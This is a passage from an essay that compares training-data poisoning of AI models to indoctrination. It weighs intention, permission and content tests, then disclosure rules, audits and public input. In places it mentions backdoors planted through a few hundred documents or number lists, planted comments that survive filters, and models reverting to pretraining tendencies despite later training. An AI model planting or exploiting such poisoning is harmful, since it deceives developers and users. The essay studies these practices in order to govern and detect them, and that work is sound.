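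Snook's definition doesn't depend on whether the teacher is sincere, so it may catch well-meaning zealots, but it would also catch careful developers. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), which compares training a model to bringing up a child, calls for models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values". That is close to what White thought indoctrinators want. A developer could reasonably want this too, because a model that gave up honesty whenever a user argued cleverly against it would be dangerous.

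Intentions can also be hard to establish. White thought that teachers who evade hard questions reveal their intentions, and Snook treated a teacher's methods and material as evidence of intention. Snook admitted that a charge of indoctrination would be hard to prove but thought this didn't matter for a definition, though it matters a great deal to a developer with billions of pages by unknown authors. Villa and colleagues point out that poisoned data is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise or poorly tuned training. Investigators can sometimes establish the aim of a whole campaign, as when a contract calls for "GPT framing", but a filter can't establish the aim of each page.

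### Without the developer's permission

If permission draws the line, text is poison when the developer hasn't knowingly accepted it, or hasn't accepted the influence that brought it in. Villa and colleagues take roughly this view, and the EU's AI Act suggests a similar one when it refers to "unauthorised third parties". Permission is easier to check than intention or content, because a developer can look up who added a file without guessing at motives or settling a moral question. The test also leaves the decision to the company accountable for the model.

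Permission also explains how the same documents can be poison in one case and not in another. *The concept of indoctrination*, a 1996 article by T. Puolimatka, describes McClellan's view that indoctrination is counterfeit teaching. It has the properties of real teaching except for one that qualifies all the others, and subverts the institution that gives teaching its point. Similarly, a banknote can be physically perfect and still be a forgery because the wrong people printed it. If forgeries are common, people stop trusting real notes too, and a developer that can't tell who is adding to its data has a similar reason to distrust all of it.

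A company that knowingly removes accurate accounts of the Tiananmen killings from its training data has its own permission, so the permission test doesn't count this as poisoning. The philosophers who wrote about indoctrination would have found this odd. Brian Crittenden (1968) thought the clearest case of indoctrination was a school that teaches the official ideology of its own society. Antony Flew's main example was Roman Catholic schools, which taught Catholic doctrine because the Church wanted them to. Flew may have been unfair to these schools, but none of the philosophers in Lang's thesis thought the Church's approval was enough to make the lessons education.

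The permission test also has trouble with staff who act against their employer. Suppose an engineer at the censoring company quietly restores the deleted accounts before training. Under the test, the engineer is a poisoner and the colleagues who deleted the accounts are curators, though many people would say the opposite. Permission still matters, because a company can't vouch for its model if every engineer edits the data according to conscience, and the next one might add something false. The engineer has arguably wronged the employer and helped the users, and calling the act just "poisoning" or just "curation" hides one of the two.

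Permission also depends on what the developer thinks it is accepting. Developers accept web pages on the assumption that they are roughly what they seem to be, and this is a better account of permission than approving each text or accepting whatever passes the filters. Nobody reads billions of pages before training a model on them, so if permission required approving each text, almost no web data would have it. If it covered whatever passes the filters, it would cover any propaganda that passes. Permission isn't valid if someone has misdescribed what is being accepted, which is why a patient's signature doesn't cover a different operation. A planted comment that poses as an ordinary reader's opinion, like those Graf and colleagues tested, would therefore be poison, while a charity's signed article that a crawler happens to collect would not. This makes the permission test depend partly on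 whether someone misled the developer, which the developer's own records won't show.

The test also ignores the permission of the people who made the data. If a developer scrapes an illustrator's pictures against her wishes, it seems odd to complain that she altered them without authorisation. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that security papers typically describe poisoning as a contest between a single attacker and a victim, but it also considers organised groups of ordinary people, who might click at random or put false details in their profiles to gain leverage over a technology company. These people act without the company's permission, but they may never have meaningfully agreed to let it use their data.

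Someone who chooses a chatbot that openly answers from a Catholic point of view has accepted its slant, and the developer has done them no wrong. So perhaps the user's permission is the one that counts, but most users don't know what they are accepting, and models affect many people who never use them, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's chatbot summarises. Requiring the public's permission would include these people, though somebody would have to give it on their behalf, and in China the government's approval is part of the problem. The developer's permission settles whether someone has interfered with the developer's work, but not whether anyone has wronged the users.

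### False or harmful results

Users care mostly about what a model tells them. On the content and effect test, people poison a model if their text makes it say false things or do harm. Villa and colleagues measure the damage from poisoning this way, by comparing a poisoned model's accuracy with that of a similar model trained without the bad text. The test doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it also applies to developers and to accidents. It would count C4's word list as poisoning if models trained on the filtered data worked worse for some speakers.

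The test works well for a claim that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, but badly for values. Wilson's account of indoctrination, as teaching uncertain beliefs as if they were certain, has the same problem. He called a belief uncertain if a "sane and sensible" person could know the evidence and still not accept it. Hare replied that people who teach Catholic doctrine consider themselves sane and sensible, and deny that the doctrine is uncertain. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) discusses a related theory, that teaching any ideology is indoctrination. He objects that this would condemn lessons on why democracy is just. Limiting the theory to false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help much, because reasonable people disagree about which ones those are.

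AI developers would also struggle to prove that someone else's text has made a model's values worse unless they define "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes researchers who try to align models with human values for rarely doing so.

Part of Wilson's idea may still be useful. He objected to teaching contested beliefs as settled, not to teaching them at all, and he wanted pupils to consider the alternatives. A developer could likewise check whether a set of documents makes a model present one side of an open dispute as settled. But somebody has to decide which disputes are open. Ranalli points out that a serious class discussion of Holocaust denial as an informed position would mislead the students. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel argues that neutral-sounding definitions of indoctrination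 always end up needing such judgments. For example, people worry less about a closed-minded attachment to individual liberty than about one to a religion, and a rule about teaching methods can't explain why.

True text can also mislead. Suppose a vaccine keeps 10,000 people out of hospital and puts 50 in. If someone published 1,000 accurate articles about the 50 and none about the 10,000, a model that learned about the vaccine from these articles would probably advise against it. We therefore have to check the model's answers as well as the documents. Bad documents also don't always produce bad answers. Training on text about misbehaving AI has sometimes improved a model's behaviour.

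Omissions are even harder to judge, because there is no document to examine. Pavel writes that almost anything a teacher puts on a classroom wall can provoke a charge of indoctrination, even a sign saying that everyone is welcome. She argues that leaving the walls bare is a value-laden choice too. Filtering training data is similar. Tice and colleagues wrote on LessWrong that they don't expect to recommend removing discussion of AI from pretraining data. A model trained without it would probably understand AI much less well, which could make it less useful for safety research.

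Every dataset leaves out almost everything people have written, so the test needs a rule for which omissions matter. One possible rule is to count an omission if it would change what a reasonable user concludes about the subject they asked about. This rule would count leaving the camps out of an answer about the Uyghurs, but not leaving out a noodle recipe.

Ranalli's *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) offers a way to judge content without first deciding whether it is true. It defines indoctrination by "epistemically insulating content", meaning content that makes it wrong even to consider the alternatives seriously. Training text might do this by describing anyone who reports a certain massacre as a foreign agent. A model that learned this would discount the sources that could correct it.

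This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't separate good curation from bad. Developers also insulate models on purpose, for instance by training them to refuse to help with a bomb no matter what a user argues. Ranalli accepts that indoctrination isn't always unethical. A pupil who dismisses flat-earth theories without considering them may be no worse off.

### Where a model differs from a pupil

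The education debate helps less with method. Willis Moore (1966) defined indoctrination by how the teacher teaches. In the version Ranalli describes, teachers indoctrinate when they get pupils to believe things without enabling them to weigh the reasons. Training always works this way, because a model doesn't weigh an argument and decide whether to accept it before its parameters change. By this standard, all curation is indoctrination.

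Hare excused such methods with small children because children grow up. He wrote that an educator is pleased to end up talking to an equal who may disagree with everything he has ever said. Few developers want that from a model. It is also unclear how far a model can move away from its early training. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models resisted later training and went back to tendencies learned in pretraining. But in experiments by Baines and colleagues, 164 contrary examples were enough to override the fair-crew charter.

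Unlike indoctrination, which wrongs the pupil, data poisoning mostly wrongs the people who use or own the model. It could also wrong the model, but only if models have interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma, whose developer erases any belief that conflicts with its goals for her, including her belief that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems. The paper calls this "wrongful brainwashing". If real models were like Emma, the developer's permission would be no defence, because the developer would be the one wronging them.

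### Two thousand documents on organ donation

Suppose a country is debating a law that would let hospitals treat every adult as an organ donor unless they have opted out. Someone writes 2,000 documents in favour of the law. The documents report real waiting lists accurately but leave out the main objections, such as that silence isn't consent. A model's answers support the law in 50 of 100 conversations when it is trained without these documents, and in 70 when they are included.

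The documents could come from four sources:

- the developer, whose staff think the law would save lives
- a charity for transplant patients, which the developer has asked for material
- the same charity without an invitation, posting the documents on the web under its own name
- a government agency that wants the law and publishes the documents under the names of invented citizens.

In practice, the developer's documents would probably have more effect, because only the developer can choose when in training they are used. To compare the sources alone, we can assume that all 2,000 documents reach the model and have the same effect in every case.

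| Who supplied the documents | Meant to harm or deceive? | Accepted by the developer? | False or harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | One-sided |
| Invited charity | No | Yes | One-sided |
| Uninvited charity | No | Only in that its crawler collected them | One-sided |
| Covert agency | Meant to deceive | No, because the agency disguised their source | One-sided, with false names |

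The content test barely distinguishes the four. Under it, a shift of 20 points towards one side of an open moral question is either harmful, in which case the developer has poisoned its own model, or harmless, in which case the agency hasn't poisoned anything. The false names make little difference, because the software that extracts text from web pages may remove them, and then the model trains on the same words.

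The developer and the invited charity pass the permission test. The uninvited charity passes only if honest labelling is enough, without the developer having to approve each source. That looser rule seems fairer, since the charity has only done what campaigners have always done, in public and under its own name. Only the agency fails the intention test. Its officials may want to save lives, but they also want people to think that many citizens reached this view by themselves.

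These verdicts can change even if the documents stay the same. Suppose the developer adds the documents because it hopes for a contract with the health ministry, and tells its users that the model is impartial. The developer then intends to deceive its users, but it still passes the permission test.

Lang's thesis does not define indoctrination by a single criterion. Wittgenstein argued that no one feature is common to everything we call a game, and Lang thinks indoctrination is similar, so a case counts if it has enough of the typical features. The same may be true of poisoning. Of the four cases, the covert agency is the clearest example of poisoning because it deceives people, lacks valid permission and makes the model one-sided, though a saboteur who plants a backdoor is an even clearer one.

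Counting features can settle what to call a case, but it doesn't show who has a complaint. Suppose the developer discovers that the agency invented the citizens but keeps the documents because it likes the arguments. The developer can no longer complain that the agency tricked it. But its users still don't know that a government agency influenced the model's answers, and the developer can't accept that on their behalf.

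## Do disclosure and fair process draw the line?

A developer can't accept a slant on its users' behalf, but it can tell them about the slant, give its reasons and let them object. Perhaps, then, shaping a model is legitimate if people do it openly, for stated reasons, and in a way that those affected can challenge.

### Plans that only work in secret

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this idea in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity, meaning that the plan would fail if announced because everyone would resist it. One of his examples is a state that makes promises to others while privately reserving the right to break them. If it admitted this, no other state would rely on its word. John Rawls built a similar requirement into *A Theory of Justice*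 (1971), where people must choose principles of justice assuming that everyone will know those principles.

In the organ donation example, the covert agency fails Kant's test because its documents rely on readers believing that ordinary citizens wrote them. The charity that posts the same arguments under its own name passes. The developer that trains on the documents in the hope of a government contract, and tells its users that the model is impartial, passes the permission test but fails Kant's. Nobody would believe its claim of impartiality if it announced its motive.

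Nightshade is easier to defend than one might expect when judged by disclosure. An artist who uses it can announce that some of the pictures on her website are poisoned, and the warning makes companies more likely to leave them all alone. Kant thought that plans which need publicity to succeed are consistent with justice. A saboteur who plants a backdoor couldn't give the same warning without ruining the plan.

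Applied strictly, though, the test is too harsh on people who resist an unjust authority. Kant used it to condemn rebellion even against a tyrant, since rebels have to hide their plans. By the same test, the engineer who secretly restores deleted accounts of the Tiananmen killings would also be in the wrong. It seems better to ask whether a plan could still go ahead if the people it affects most were told about it. The model's users might well be glad to hear what the engineer did, although the employer would stop it.

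Henry Sidgwick defended some secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it could be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and that it was better for most people not to believe this. A developer convinced that it knows the best values might reason the same way. But secrecy would cut it off from the people most likely to notice a mistake. The makers of the C4 dataset had published their scripts, so outsiders could show what its word list had removed.

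### Four conditions from health care

Kant saw that his publicity test can show that a plan is unjust but not that it is just. A ruler with enough power doesn't need to hide an unjust plan, so a fair process needs more than publicity.

Norman Daniels and James Sabin described a fair process in "Limits to Health Care" (1997), an article about American health insurers. Insurers can't pay for every treatment, and people disagree on moral grounds about which ones should come first. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a legitimate decision. The insurer must publish the decision and its reasons. The reasons must be ones fair-minded people would accept as relevant, even if they would have decided differently. Patients must be able to appeal, and the insurer must revise its policy when new evidence or arguments come up. Someone must also make sure the insurer meets these first three conditions.

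AI developers are in a similar position: they are private companies settling moral questions for millions of people who disagree. Under the same conditions, a developer would disclose what it adds, removes or repeats to change a model's values. It would give reasons people could accept without sharing its politics, and let people contest its choices. An outsider would check that it did all this. Existing laws deal mostly with the first condition, disclosure.

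### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format of the summary, which must cover every stage of training, including alignment.

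California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites and lists twelve topics for it, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). Systems built for national security and offered only to federal agencies are exempt. Shen, Liu and colleagues explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that the penalties come from California's general unfair competition law.

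| | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Main datasets, plus the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | One of three very broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers |
| Filtering | Steps that bear on legal rights, such as removing illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose |
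| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any, with the purpose optional |
| Retrieval | Optional | Not listed |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |

For the EU's domain list, a large company that scraped 20 million domains would have to name two million, too many for a person to read, though a program could search them. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

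For anyone interested in values, the larger problem is that the EU template doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources. The European Commission says the template protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The Olmo 3 developers dropped some documents and repeated others seven times. A company could drop newspapers it dislikes and repeat those it likes in the same way, and it wouldn't have to mention this in its summary. Open Future, which had proposed its own blueprint for the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the final version accepts approximate ranges where the group wanted precise figures.

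California's law comes closer to requiring reasons, since developers must explain the purpose of any data cleaning. But it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators made the bill vaguer by changing "a description" of the datasets to a high-level summary, after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility.

### Late and vague summaries

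The EU duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a training data summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. By December, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 80, according to its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab had found none for another 46 models that it thinks need one. The EU's AI Office was investigating compliance.

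The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a public Swiss model, got an A and an A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. The lab looks particularly at whether copyright holders and others can use a summary to enforce their rights, so a good grade doesn't mean a company has explained which values it selected for.

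AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems with the summaries found by August. Some were several links away from any page about the model. Some used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company did anything. No company named the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them. Most companies disclosed that they used Common Crawl but not which releases. Listing the releases would be easy and would help a great deal, because anyone could then search them to check whether a propaganda network's pages were in the developer's starting material.

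OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted disclosures about their training data in California. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed and the other two brief. OpenAI's document lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The same list would be accurate whether a model was trained to praise the Chinese government or to criticise it.

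### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued to block the California law on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). It also argued that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is an indirect attempt to influence the views Grok expresses.

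In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. The judge found nothing in the law aimed at regulating models' output. He wrote that some people might use the summaries to avoid models whose data they consider politically biased, and that consumers are entitled to do so. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because a fuller record might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

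The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). One of the judges asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended.

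The case is awkward for the law's supporters because vaguer summaries put trade secrets at less risk, but it is also harder to show that they help anyone.

### Publishing the values, and asking the public

Some developers also publish the values they want their models to have, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. These documents give reasons, which training summaries rarely do, and anyone can compare them with what the model does. If the two don't match, something has gone wrong, whether through poisoning or poor training. But such a document only states an intention, and the model that Baines and colleagues trained kept endorsing its charter after it had learned to act otherwise.

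A company can publish its values without letting anyone else influence them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, sought public input in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. The two models were about as capable as each other and scored about the same on a measure of political opinions.

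Later projects tried to get beyond simple votes. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had 500 Americans talk through contested cases, such as how a chatbot should advise someone considering an abortion. The participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. About 89% considered the result fair even if their own value had not won. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries and compared their views with its Model Spec. It changed the document on some points where respondents disagreed with it and left others unchanged.

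In all three projects, the organisers chose the participants and the questions, and no developer had to follow the answers. Daniels and Sabin would call this publicity with some consultation, because nobody could appeal. The projects also asked the public only how a model should behave, not which web pages to drop or repeat in training, although those choices affect a model's values too.

### Audits

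The most revealing disclosures so far have come from outsiders who examined the data themselves. Dodge and colleagues examined C4, Waight and colleagues examined CulturaX, and DFRLab examined Common Crawl. They could do so because all three collections are public. Most commercial training sets are private, so an auditor has to rely on the company's word or get some form of access.

Shen and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. An auditor might submit a document and learn only whether it was in the training data, see a random sample, or see everything. To check whether the data represents a society fairly, the auditor would need at least a large random sample, which neither the EU nor California requires. Courts sometimes order access, as when a judge in a copyright case against OpenAI allowed data owners to inspect training data.

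Without audits, training summaries may be wrong. They are usually compared to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't encouraging. In 1994 the US food regulator tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulator later gave up random testing.

The table gives my estimate of what the required summaries and a thorough audit would have revealed in some of the earlier cases.

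| Case | Summaries, honestly completed | Audit of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | That the developer removed offensive text | That it also removed much African American English |
| Stories of well-behaved AI | That the developer used synthetic text, and perhaps why | What the AI does in the stories |
| Chinese state media | Little, because most of the text comes from ordinary websites | The shared wording |
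| Reports that censors deleted | Nothing | A gap, if the auditor compares the data with uncensored sources |
| Pravda pages in Common Crawl | "Common Crawl" | The pages, though not every copy or paraphrase |
| A backdoor in 250 documents | Nothing | Possibly the documents, if they look odd |
| Israeli-funded sites found by search | Nothing | Nothing, unless the audit covers retrieval |
| Changes to Grok's prompt | Nothing | Nothing |

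C4 is the best argument for audits. Its makers had an honest and respectable reason for filtering it with a word list, and most readers would have been satisfied with a summary that gave that reason. The harm was found only when someone checked what the list had removed.

Many audits also miss text that a model has paraphrased, because they search for matching strings of words. A reader wouldn't have seen anything wrong with the number lists that planted a German-language backdoor in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments, either. And a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a balanced model, because post-training can add or remove a slant.

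### Trade secrets and attackers

Disclosure carries risks, as developers rightly point out. Rivals can learn from a list of sources, and attackers can learn from a description of filters. Graf and colleagues used Olmo's published methods to calculate the odds that a planted comment would survive, and a real attacker could do the same.

But the public rarely needs the details that most need protection. Announcing that a developer adds stories in which an AI tells the truth gives a saboteur almost no help. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summary the state requires to a list of ingredients and points out that developers don't have to hand over datasets or source code. According to Popular AI, xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That may be true of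 an unusual licensed archive, but it is hard to believe of a public dataset like Common Crawl.

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested that officials may keep something secret if they openly say that they are doing so and why, so that the public can debate the secrecy itself. A developer could likewise say that it withholds its filter settings for security reasons and let an independent auditor see them. By this standard, a government that keeps its political test questions secret should at least explain who checks them for fairness.

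Cryptography might eventually reduce the conflict. Shen and colleagues discuss methods that let a developer commit to a dataset before training, in effect by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, and later prove that it trained on nothing else. This could rule out a secret late addition without revealing the data. It wouldn't show whether the data was slanted to begin with, so someone would still have to inspect the data.

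### Censorship in public, slant by vote

China's rules for training data are a counterexample to any test based on publicity alone, because they are public and still keep accurate history out of models. Kant's warning about powerful rulers applies here. The rules do much worse on the other conditions, because someone researching a massacre couldn't be expected to accept protecting the nation's image as a reason, and nobody can appeal the removal of true information. The aims of the American purchasing order are also public, and it raises the same questions about reasons and appeals.

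Public participation doesn't guarantee fairness either, because a majority can vote for a slant. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI tried to prevent this. Their voting software, Polis, sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Leaving aside a small correction for groups with few votes, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose there are 700 people in one group and 300 in another, voting on two statements:

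| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 70% | 65% | 68.5% | 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46 |

A simple vote would rank A slightly higher, but the consensus score strongly favours B. This protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it removes statements that divide people. The public's constitution therefore tends to omit the subjects where a slant is most likely, leaving the developer to decide them. The method also protects only groups that voted. If only Americans vote, they can agree on a rule that suits them, and a chatbot will apply it to people in Nigeria.

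Constitutional democracies deal with this problem by protecting some things from majority vote. An equivalent rule for training data might bar any majority from ordering the removal of well-documented facts. But applying that rule requires judging content, so fair process alone can't draw the line.

### Text that nobody voted on

Most training text was written without any formal process. Nobody deliberated over what the web should contain, and the people who wrote it didn't explain their reasons to anyone. If training data were legitimate only when a fair process had produced it, almost no web page would qualify.

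It makes more sense to apply the requirement to people with power over the whole dataset. A novelist who writes about a murderous robot doesn't control what a model learns and has no duty to consult anyone. The developer decides whether to collect the novel, how much weight to give it and what to train on afterwards, and can give reasons for those decisions and hear appeals against them. Training on unfiltered web data is also a decision that people can ask the developer to defend.

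Outsiders who set out to change a model fall somewhere in between. It is reasonable to expect a small charity not to hide who it is when it posts an article, but not to expect it to hold a public vote first. It is also reasonable to expect more from a government that can fill the web with its own views or remove other people's. Developers could make honesty easier by providing a public place to submit documents, with the submitter's name attached and an answer from the developer. Honest advocates would then have a better option than they have now, and those who still chose to scatter text across the web would have less excuse.
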